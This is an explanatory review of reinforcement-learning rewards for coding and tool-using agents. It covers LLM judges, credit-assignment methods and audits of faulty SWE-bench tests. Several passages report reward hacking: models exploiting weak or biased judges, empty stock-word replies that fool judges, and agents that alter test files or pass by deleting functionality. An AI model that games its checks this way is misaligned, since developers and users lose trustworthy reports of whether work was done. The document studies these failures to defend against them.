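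$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k} ,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. A correct patch without an explanation gets 0.8. A patch that drops customers but meets the other two items gets 0.5. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, an ordinary pass/fail check is the same formula with a single item.

A developer can read the item scores to see why a run earned its reward. Graded scores need some care in GRPO, because a judge may score the same answer slightly differently each time. If seven runs get 0.80 and one gets 0.82 by chance, dividing by the standard deviation gives that run an advantage of about $+2.65$, the same as if it were the only success in the group. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains a research agent on a judge's partial credit, therefore subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

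### What happens when a model trains against the judge

All the accuracy figures for judges so far come from fixed sets of answers or runs. A judge that does well on these can do much worse once a model trains against it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judging its answers against rubrics. On medical answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three more capable models on 83% of rubric items, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. During training, the researchers regularly counted how many of the judge's newly credited items all three panel models rejected.

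| Judge used in training | Newly credited medical items rejected by the panel (%) | Newly credited science items rejected by the panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39 to 65 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21, no upward trend | 19–28, no upward trend |

So a nine-point difference on a fixed test grew much larger in training. By the end, the panel rejected about two thirds of what the model had learned to do to satisfy the weaker judge on medical questions. Typically, the weaker judge had given credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a claim. After step 200, the model trained with the weaker judge lost a quarter of its gain on an outside medical benchmark, while the other model kept improving.

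The stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. Judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges that rated overall quality without a rubric preferred its answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most rubric items rewarded including some piece of content, and few penalised padding or mistakes, so even a perfect judge following the rubric would have made the same error.

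Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see how a model finds them. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed an irrelevant feature, such as a certain format or praise for itself. In six of eight settings, the reward with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. This divergence began between steps 68 and 478, and it began earlier when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. The worst case was the bonus for self-praise in medical questions. The model scored 42.8 on the benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after training with it. Because the researchers planted the biases, the experiment shows how exploitation develops but not how often it happens with ordinary judges.

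Ordinary judges are sometimes fooled even when they can see the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a model that stopped solving problems during training and wrote only a few stock words. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept passing these replies even though it was given the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten replies without any content. On one dataset, the Qwen judge passed them 51.4% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude 4 0.7%.

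Huang and colleagues had a similar result when they tried to improve their small judge. After they fine-tuned it on labelled examples, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rule had missed in a fixed set, up from 49%, and passed fewer wrong answers. But about 450 iterations into training a model with this judge, its rewards rose sharply, while scores from GPT-4o, which they used as a check, did not improve and then fell steeply. The best model from this run scored 55.6%, below the 57.3% reached with the less accurate judge.

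The prompt may be part of the reason. Zhao and colleagues found that a judge is much harder to fool when it sees the two answers without the question. Huang and colleagues added the question to the prompt for their fine-tuned judges, which suggests that the untrained ones worked without it. That would also help explain why the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was fooled by only 1.2% of their tricks on average. Either way, simple tricks fooled the small untrained judge about as often as they fooled many other judges. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they trained was too weak to find these tricks.

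### Making a judge harder to exploit

One way to make a judge harder to fool is to train it on misleading replies. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, cut each one off after its first sentence, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the empty replies, including ones that were not in the training data. The 7-billion-parameter version also agreed closely with human reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement), so the extra examples did not make it reject everything. These examples cover only empty openings, and Zhao and colleagues leave other misleading cues, such as a closing claim to have checked the result, to later work.

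Another option is to stop the judge from writing out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained a model with xVerify, a judge that outputs only a verdict. xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and training did not collapse. They think written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the judge. The evidence is a single training run on mathematics, and the approach is hard to apply to agent tasks, where a judge may need to reason through a long record.

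Rules can also limit the damage. Huang and colleagues recommend using a rule alone where it recognises nearly all correct answers, and elsewhere having a judge check the answers the rule rejects. This keeps the rule's reliable passes but doesn't protect against tricks, because an empty reply that fails the rule still goes to the judge. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines rules with a reward model's graded scores and reports better results than with model judges alone. Simply adding the two scores often made training unstable, so the method ties the graded scores to the rule's verdicts.

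*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric items at each training step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues propose deciding when to stop training by comparing the model's answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In their runs, the two sets of answers grew more similar for as long as the panel found improvement. With the weaker judge, they stopped converging midway through training, although the judge's rewards were still rising.

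Agent tasks offer a defence that mathematics doesn't, because a judge can inspect the result directly. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes judges that run their own checks in the live application, and agents that learn to collect screenshots as proof of their work. For the sales export, a judge could open the file and compare the number of rows with the number of sales in the database, instead of relying on the agent's description of its patch. The survey still lists the reliability of judges under long training as an open problem.

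## The case for crediting single steps instead of whole runs

Even a judge that opens the exported file and counts its rows gives only one verdict on the whole run, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every command the agent issued. Some researchers therefore try to identify which steps led to the result and to reward or discourage only those.

### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

The table shows how one wrong verdict changes the advantages in four groups of eight attempts at the sales export.

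| Correct runs | Wrong verdict | Advantages with correct verdicts | Advantages with the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A sandbox crash counts as a fail | all 0 | crashed run −2.65, other seven +0.38 |
| 1 | The correct run fails | correct run +2.65, others −0.38 | all 0 |
| 1 | One incorrect run passes | correct run +2.65, others −0.38 | both passes +1.73, other six −0.58 |
| 4 | One correct run fails | correct runs +1, others −1 | three passes +1.29, all five fails −0.77 |

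When all eight runs are correct, accurate verdicts would leave the model unchanged, but a single crash strongly trains it against a good repair. When the only correct run fails the check, the model learns nothing from a rare success. When an incorrect run passes alongside the correct one, half of the reinforcement goes to a patch that training should have discouraged.

In the evenly split group, the wrongly failed run gets −0.77 instead of +1, a smaller error than the −2.65. False fails therefore do the most damage on tasks the agent has nearly mastered. If the agent always repairs the export correctly and 1% of gradings crash, about 8% of its groups of eight contain a crash. Only those groups change the model, so everything it still learns from the task comes from sandbox faults.

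### Mixed steps under a correct verdict

Credit can go to the wrong steps even when the verifier judges every run correctly. Suppose the agent reads the accountant's import script in half of its runs and learns from it that every sale must appear in the file. Those runs pass 60% of the time, and the others 40%. Half of all runs pass, so a passing run gets an advantage of about +1 and a failing run about −1. Reading the script gets an average advantage of $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$, but training still discourages it in the 40% of script-reading runs that fail.

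The average has the right sign, but it takes about 100 runs with this step to distinguish +0.2 from random variation (at two standard errors). A long run contains many such steps, and one update changes the probabilities of all of them. A pass can also reinforce careless steps. If an agent fixes the export and also overwrites a settings file that no test reads, a pass makes both actions more likely. Over many runs, the effects of passes and fails on the overwriting should cancel out, but only if overwriting is no more common in passing runs than in failing ones.

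### Replaying a run with one action changed

One way to find out whether a step mattered is to return to that point and take a different one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, do this for coding agents by saving and restoring the sandbox:

1. The agent makes eight runs at a task, and the tests grade each one.
2. In each run, the software picks up to four steps at which the model was unsure what to do. It prefers edits and shell commands to steps that only read a file.
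3. It restores the sandbox to the moment before each chosen step, has the model take a different action, and lets the agent continue to the end.
4. The tests grade the alternative ending.
5. The chosen step receives the difference between the two rewards as its advantage:

$$A_t = R(\text{original run}) - R(\text{alternative run}).$$

Every other step gets the run's reward minus the group's average. The alternative runs serve only for comparison, and the model does not train on them.

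In one example, the agent repaired a parameter check but made a typo in an error message, so the patch failed. An alternative edit from the same point passed, so the original edit received a credit of $0 - 1 = -1$. If an alternative to an earlier search for the right file had been tried and had also failed, the search would have received $0 - 0 = 0$ instead of a share of the blame.

A single comparison is weak evidence, because the agent's later actions are partly random. On a task with a 50% pass rate, a step that makes no difference still gets +1 or −1 half the time.

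The comparison also requires a restored sandbox to behave like the original. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore ran each task's reference solution three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and kept only tasks whose test outcomes never changed. This removed 166 SWE-Gym tasks (6.8%) and 9.4% of those in SWE-rebench, another collection of GitHub issues. They also kept the versions of downloadable packages constant and replayed recorded web responses.

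They trained a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. The figures below are averages over three training runs. An H100-hour is one hour on one H100 graphics processor.

| | GRPO | GRPO, trained longer | Counterfactual replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs used for training | 24,000 | 37,824 | 24,000 |
| H100-hours | 188 | 321 | 321 |
| Tasks solved (%) | 36.4 | 36.7 | 41.7 |

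Replay takes 71% more processor time for the same number of training runs, but giving GRPO the same extra time improved it almost not at all. Replay's advantage does depend on restoration taking little compute. In a smaller experiment, with 48 H100-hours per method and one training run each, replay scored 36.2% and GRPO 33.4%. When the researchers quadrupled the compute needed for saving, restoring and replaying, replay completed fewer runs and its score fell to 33.2%.

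The alternative endings might also help simply by finding more successful patches. To test this, Li, Wang and colleagues trained another model, replacing the original run with a better alternative and using ordinary GRPO advantages. On the small budget, this model solved 34.4% of tasks, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 36.2% for replay, so most of the gain seems to come from how replay assigns credit. It is less clear which mistakes the model stopped making, because incomplete fixes fell from about 25% to 14% of all tasks, but failures that the researchers' program could not classify rose from none to 11%.

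### Tracing credit through the verifier's own checks

Replay needs additional runs. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gets information about single steps from the verifier. Many programmatic verifiers make several checks but report only the combined verdict. Suppose the shop owner asks for a $20 refund on order 123, and the verifier checks that the refund exists, that the amount is right and that no other order changed. If the agent issues the refund and then cancels order 124 by mistake, the verifier's code detects that the third check failed, but GRPO receives only a 0.

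VICT (verifier-instrumented credit tracing) works like this:

1. A developer writes an adapter that exposes the checks separately. The software uses it only if the combined checks reproduce the original verdicts, including those on deliberately altered runs.
2. The software links an action to a check only if the log shows that the action changed, revealed, finalised or violated what the check examines.
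3. It looks for a small set of checks that explains the result. For a run above the group's average, these are checks whose failure would have lowered the score. For a run below it, they are checks whose repair would have raised the score.
4. It adds a limited correction to the run's ordinary advantage, but only for actions linked to those checks. Without a reliable link it abstains, and the action keeps the ordinary advantage.

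In the example, the correction applies only to the cancellation. Looking up the order and issuing the refund keep the failed run's negative advantage, so training still discourages these useful steps, though less than it discourages the mistake.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

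| Source of credit | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only (GRPO) | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| VICT with randomly chosen links | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| A reward for every satisfied check | 88.6 | 78.2 |
| VICT | 93.7 | 83.6 |

Linking checks to random actions brings almost no benefit, so it matters that the credit reaches the right actions. But rewarding every satisfied check without tracing it to specific actions achieves about two thirds of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using separate checks, and the rest from tracing them to actions.

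Each adapter took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and training on the two benchmarks took 12–17% longer. The method abstained more often where the verifier was more complicated, from 8.1% on ALFWorld to 15.8% on the airline tasks of *τ-bench*. It is also hard to apply to a model judge that gives only an overall impression, which has no separate checks to expose. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test it on coding, where one edit can affect many tests and several edits can affect the same test.

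### Separating tool calls from the written answer

*SLCA-GRPO* divides a run more coarsely, into the agent's tool calls and its final answer to the user. In one example, a customer asks whether an order can be refunded to the original payment method. The agent correctly looks up the order and the refund policy, which allows only store credit for opened electronics, but then answers "Yes". If GRPO applies one combined reward to the whole run, the wrong answer can lead it to discourage both correct lookups.

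The method prevents this in four steps:

1. The software treats the last block of text the agent wrote as the answer, and everything the agent wrote before it as the tool part.
2. It scores the tool part for correctness and efficiency, and the answer for quality.
3. It normalises each kind of score separately across the group, which gives every run two advantages.
4. It applies the first advantage only to the tool part and the second only to the answer.

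Suppose four of eight runs make the right calls, and two of those four also give the right answer. Two of the four runs with wrong calls give the right answer too. If GRPO adds 1 point for right calls and 1 point for a right answer, a run with the right calls and the wrong answer scores 1. That is the group's average, so the run's advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. If calls and answers have separate advantages, the run's calls get +1 and its answer gets −1.

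With the same data and rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 79.13% on new tasks from the training dataset, 2.53 points more than with GRPO. It also gained 1.36 points on BFCL and 9.15 points on τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*. The method needs no additional runs, but it needs a good score for each part. All the calls in a run still share one advantage. Because the answer's score no longer affects the calls, a missing lookup that leads to a wrong answer goes uncorrected unless it lowers the tool score.

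### How KAT-Coder's developers score the work behind a patch

KAT-Coder's developers also assess how an agent reached its result, starting before reinforcement learning, when they select runs for the model to imitate. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, fixed rules first remove invalid or exploitative runs. The team then scores the remaining runs on criteria such as how well the agent explored the repository, found the fault, reasoned before editing, kept the patch small, tested its changes and recovered from mistakes. It removes passing runs that relied on shortcuts, such as hard-coded results, or gives them less weight.

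The team also found that many failed runs come close to a solution. The agent edits the right part of the code, for example, but never reads the test assertion that would have shown what was missing. The developers recover some of these near misses in two stages:

1. They give the agent a hint about what to inspect, without revealing the solution. Hints alone raised the pass rate on tasks that had never passed to roughly 20%.
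2. They keep the verified patch and have a model write a new run from the original task, without the hint. They retain it only if it passes the tests, agrees with the patch and contains no trace of the hint.

This turns wasted attempts into usable examples, but in the new run the agent appears to discover on its own something it needed a hint to find. A model that imitates such runs may learn to state conclusions without learning how to reach them.

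During reinforcement learning, failed runs get some reward for finding the relevant files and for the share of tests they pass. Malformed and repeated tool calls reduce the reward in every run. PPO credits single steps using a second network, the critic, which estimates the reward. A step that raises this estimate gets a positive advantage. The team preferred PPO to GRPO partly because production software often splits one session into several training samples, for instance when it summarises old messages, and these samples no longer share a starting point.

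During training, KAT-Coder's critic also receives information from later in the run, which can include the test results and the final verdict. This should make its estimates more accurate, but it could also make them useless for crediting single steps. A critic that relied entirely on the final verdict would predict the same reward at every step. KAT-Coder's benchmark results reflect many changes at once, so they are weak evidence for any one form of step scoring.

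### The reply that final outcomes can suffice

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that step credit compensates for a shortage of attempts. GRPO needs both passes and fails in a group, and a group of $n$ runs that each pass with probability $p$ contains both with probability

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n .$$

If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 34% with eight runs and 81% with 32. A hard task that seemed useless or even harmful with small groups of runs can therefore become a regular source of learning with larger ones. Pu and colleagues reject partial credit because it may reward progress along an approach that can't succeed.

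Their second concern is that training many times on the same few tasks can narrow the agent's behaviour until it stops trying new approaches. They therefore make only one update from each batch of runs, keep a small penalty for moving away from the original model, and give every token equal weight so that long runs count fully.

Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with 32 runs per task and a reward only when every test passed, and its score on AppWorld's standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. The score was 63.1% when they used eight runs per task, and 77.7% when they kept 32 runs but rewarded the share of tests passed. They trained each variant only once and describe the 1.8-point difference between the two rewards as suggestive. A 9-billion-parameter coding model trained on similar principles improved from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

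In the comparison of group sizes, the model trained with groups of eight also saw only a quarter as many runs, so its lower score may reflect less training as well as fewer mixed groups. Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal compute the most important open check on their claim. Their approach also takes a lot of compute. The AppWorld training used 259,200 runs and about 2,690 GPU-hours on a set of 90 tasks.

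Larger groups also collect more wrong verdicts. On a task the agent cannot solve, a 10% false-pass rate puts at least one false pass in 97% of groups of 32, compared with 57% of groups of eight. These groups count as informative under the formula. Pu and colleagues reduce another source of error by excluding runs that ended in a server fault from the group's average. Crashes caused by the agent's own code still count as fails. Comparable training runs levelled off near 47% before the team stabilised the sandbox and reached 73–74% afterwards. Their case for outcome-only rewards therefore depends on developers having already done much of this repair work.

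Pu and colleagues tested a partial reward for the whole run, not separate credit for its steps, so their results don't directly refute step credit. The replay and VICT experiments used groups of eight, the size at which outcome-only training did badly on AppWorld. Counterfactual replay with four replays per run can also grade up to 40 endings per task, so GRPO with groups of 32 or more would be a fairer comparison than GRPO with groups of eight.

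*LexiHorizon* (2026), on training search agents, takes a middle position. It argues that a reward for the answer alone gives an agent too little incentive to keep exploring, and adds a limited bonus for tool calls. A run receives the bonus only if its answer has earned some reward, so an agent can't collect it by searching without ever finding an answer.

### What happens to a wrong verdict

Random errors affect counterfactual replay in much the same way as they affect GRPO. If the original action leads to a correct result with probability $p$ and the alternative with probability $p'$, the average difference between their verdicts is

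$$\mathbb{E}[A_t] = J\,(p - p') .$$

As long as J is positive, the credit is weaker but still has the right sign on average. Any single comparison can be wrong, and each replay adds another verdict that a sandbox fault could corrupt.

However, replay does not correct systematic errors, such as the export test's rejection of a dash for a missing postcode. If the original run writes a dash and the alternative leaves the cell empty, replay gives the edit that wrote the dash −1. Ordinary GRPO would discourage the whole run, including the agent's correct diagnosis of the bug. Replay can spare the diagnosis, but it teaches the model the test's arbitrary preference more efficiently than GRPO would.

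If the test is too loose, an edit that drops customers passes. An alternative that keeps every customer also passes, so comparing the two gives the faulty edit a credit of 0 and does not correct it. If the alternative crashes, the faulty edit gets +1. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore require a trustworthy verifier. In their evaluation, the agent tampered with the test files instead of fixing the code on 3.9% of tasks with replay and 4.3% with GRPO. They conclude that better credit alone does not stop agents from exploiting the verifier.

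VICT reproduces the verifier's errors by design, since the software accepts an adapter only if it matches the original verdicts. A requirement the verifier never checks can't earn credit. VICT may still help indirectly, because a developer who has to list the checks is more likely to notice that none of them counts the sales in the file.

Separate rewards can even discourage tool calls that help the user. In another example from *SLCA-GRPO*, a customer asks where her order is. The agent retrieves the order's full history instead of calling the function for its current status, then answers correctly. The tool score is still negative. In a combined reward, the good answer could offset that penalty, but with separate advantages, training discourages the call however good the answer is.

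KAT-Coder's selection of runs can correct a wrong verdict from the tests, because it removes some runs that passed them. The correction comes from checking the run a second time, with rules and process scores, rather than from dividing the reward more finely. If the second check also misses the dropped customers, the faulty run stays in the examples the model learns to imitate.

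## How often software tests disagree with the request

Automated program repair systems produced patches that passed tests by removing functionality long before language models could write bug fixes. One well-known system, GenProg, altered a program's code until it passed a test suite, and reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked these patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for only 2 defects. Some of the acceptance tests had checked only that the program finished with exit code 0. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on the test inputs, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which could only remove functionality and found correct patches for 3 defects. They concluded that a test suite may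 suit human developers but not a system that works with less context.

GenProg's tests accepted incorrect patches. Tests for today's coding agents can also reject correct solutions, and the right remedy depends on which error is more common. A model judge that rechecks only failed solutions can't catch incorrect ones that passed, and stricter tests can reject more correct solutions.

### Tests written for one change

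SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from resolved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python repositories. The fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests come from those projects, and the agent never sees them. Before adding a task, the benchmark's developers run the tests on the broken code and on the reference solution, but not on a second correct solution.

The people who wrote these tests had already chosen a solution and wanted to detect later changes that broke it. For that purpose, it does no harm if a test calls a helper function by name or compares an error message word for word. But an agent that has seen only the issue can't know the name or the wording.

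OpenAI describes such a case from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for type hints to appear in generated diagrams. The original developer added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagram.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from the web framework Django. A date field crashed when a request contained an enormous year, and the issue included only a request to fix the crash. The test passes only if the field returns the string "0-0-0". A patch that stops the crash by returning the submitted values, as the field already did for other invalid dates, fails the test.

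Tests can also cover more than the request does. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate bugs in a function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI knew about these faults when it released SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three software experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed free of serious faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit for faults that the first review had missed, covering the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

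The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of all the problems, the tests enforced a particular implementation, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, they checked functionality that the description didn't mention, as in the SymPy case. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems that the audit examined. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If the reviewers were right, the true share for the whole benchmark is at least that high, because the audit didn't examine the other 362 problems. The audit also chose problems that a strong model often fails, so it was suited to finding tests that are too strict. It was less suited to finding tests that are too loose, which are more likely to be among the problems the model always passes.

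OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. An overly strict test can therefore reward a model for remembering the original fix.

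OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, withdrew the recommendation. The audit worked in two stages:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as potentially broken.
2. Two groups reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its repository and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task.

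The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through. OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories, which cause different kinds of wrong verdicts.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Typical wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests accept only one way of solving the problem | False fail |
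| Underspecified prompt | The tests enforce a requirement that the agent could not reasonably infer | False fail, if the user would have accepted the result |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests skip part of the requested feature | False pass |
| Misleading prompt | The description points to different behaviour from the tests | False fail for following the description, false pass for departing from it |

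The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt that specified one space when the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the prompt failed.

Low-coverage tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review and in 9.4% according to the engineers. On either count, most of the broken tasks had another main fault, usually one that produces false fails. An independent audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found more leniency. Claude examined 100 tasks for the audit, and the post lists lenient tests among the most common problems. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Although the tasks were chosen at random, the audit is weaker evidence than OpenAI's reviews because it relies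 heavily on one model's reading of the tests.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro by the time of the audit. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through loose tests, good guesses or memorized solutions.

Auditors also ask whether an agent could have known what the tests would check, which is slightly different from asking whether the tests agree with the user. For example, a hidden test for the sales export might count the rows and fail any file with missing customers. An auditor might call the task underspecified because the shop owner's message doesn't mention this requirement. But she does want every sale in the file, so she would also reject a patch that drops customers, even if the test is unfair to the agent.

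### From broken tasks to wrong verdicts

To find out how many individual verdicts are wrong, researchers have to judge patches written by agents against a standard other than the tests. A count of broken tasks doesn't provide that number.

Aggarwal and Hu examined patches that had failed the tests. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both judged that the tests would reject some reasonable solution. The models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, they caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. A model then loosened the tests of the flagged Verified tasks, and the researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, all from the benchmark's 30 best submissions. With the looser tests, 1,331 (61%) passed.

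Some of those 1,331 patches are probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit for the flagged tasks.

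Estimates of false passes vary more. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified were wrong, averaged over three systems, and another that found 12.75% in a manual analysis of 251 patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated stronger tests for Verified, which rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports this as 2,184 of 11,041 patches, counted after the researchers had removed or revised new tests that were tied too closely to the reference solution on 53 tasks.

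Together, these results give a rough picture of verdicts on SWE-bench Verified across 15,000 attempts, from 30 submissions that each attempted 500 tasks. The two top-30 lists may differ, although their pass counts are nearly equal.

| | Passed the original tests | Failed the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after regrading | 8,857 | 1,331 |
| Wrong after regrading | 2,184 | 2,628 |

On these numbers, false passes outnumber false fails, even though OpenAI's audits mostly found the kinds of fault that cause false fails. The false-fail rate is about 13% (1,331 of 10,188 correct patches) and the false-pass rate is about 45% (2,184 of 4,812 wrong ones), so Youden's J is about 0.4. The true J could be higher or lower, because the estimate leaves out any false fails on tasks that the two judges didn't both flag, and the stronger tests may reject some valid patches.

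Tests written specifically for a benchmark have gaps too. The company Datacurve wrote its own tests for its benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve also reported wrong verdicts on about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed, a result in which it has an obvious interest. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating verifiers, later audited 106 DeepSWE tasks by deleting one part of the reference solution at a time. In 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still earned full marks. The count doesn't measure how much the missing parts would matter to a user.

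### What maintainers would merge

The regrading described so far replaced one set of tests with another. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, instead asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub as they would real contributions, without being told who or what had written them, and either accepted each patch or requested changes.

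Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own project's past decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this rate as the best that can be expected and divides the models' merge rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Test pass rates need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

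The merge rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that about 57% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. So maintainers rejected roughly 60% of the patches that had passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

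The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. This is hard to check because some human patches may have failed only because the project's standards had changed, and maintainers may have recognised others that were already in the code. The results were similar when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it at least about 80% of the way to being mergeable.

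Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of rejections involved basic functional errors. Patches with such errors are false passes even if code quality is ignored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches had functional errors. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality.

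METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Human contributors usually revise a patch when reviewers request changes, but the agents couldn't revise theirs. Better prompting might also have prevented many of the complaints about style, and the models are no longer recent. These caveats limit what the result shows about the agents' ability, but the tests still passed patches that the maintainers wouldn't have accepted as they stood. That matters for training, where a verifier has to score each patch as submitted.

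In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. That share is lower than the 16% that OpenAI's audit found, but the sample was small and not random, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true share of up to about 19%.

### Whether maintainability belongs to the user's intent

The number of rejected patches that count as false passes depends on whether the user wanted maintainable code. The maintainers of scikit-learn do, because they will have to read and change it for years. They don't write "follow our conventions" in every issue, but a competent contributor would see the conventions in the surrounding code and follow them. A patch that works but ignores them can therefore be a false pass.

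The shop owner, by contrast, may never look at the export script. If she needs it only for one month's accounts, she has little reason to care how it is written. But if another developer has to change it next year, she will pay for the extra hours the defect causes, even though she couldn't have identified it herself. A verifier given only the task can't determine which case applies.

Even where maintainability matters, a maintainer's verdict would be an unreliable reward. In METR's study, maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had previously accepted. A pass/fail reward based directly on such reviews would also wrongly fail a substantial share of acceptable patches. A developer might do better to reward functional correctness first and give quality a smaller weight.

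### What the counts mean for training

These error rates all come from benchmarks and don't carry over directly to training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence by auditing SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. SWE-Gym's tasks also come from past pull requests, but they didn't go through the human screening that produced Verified.

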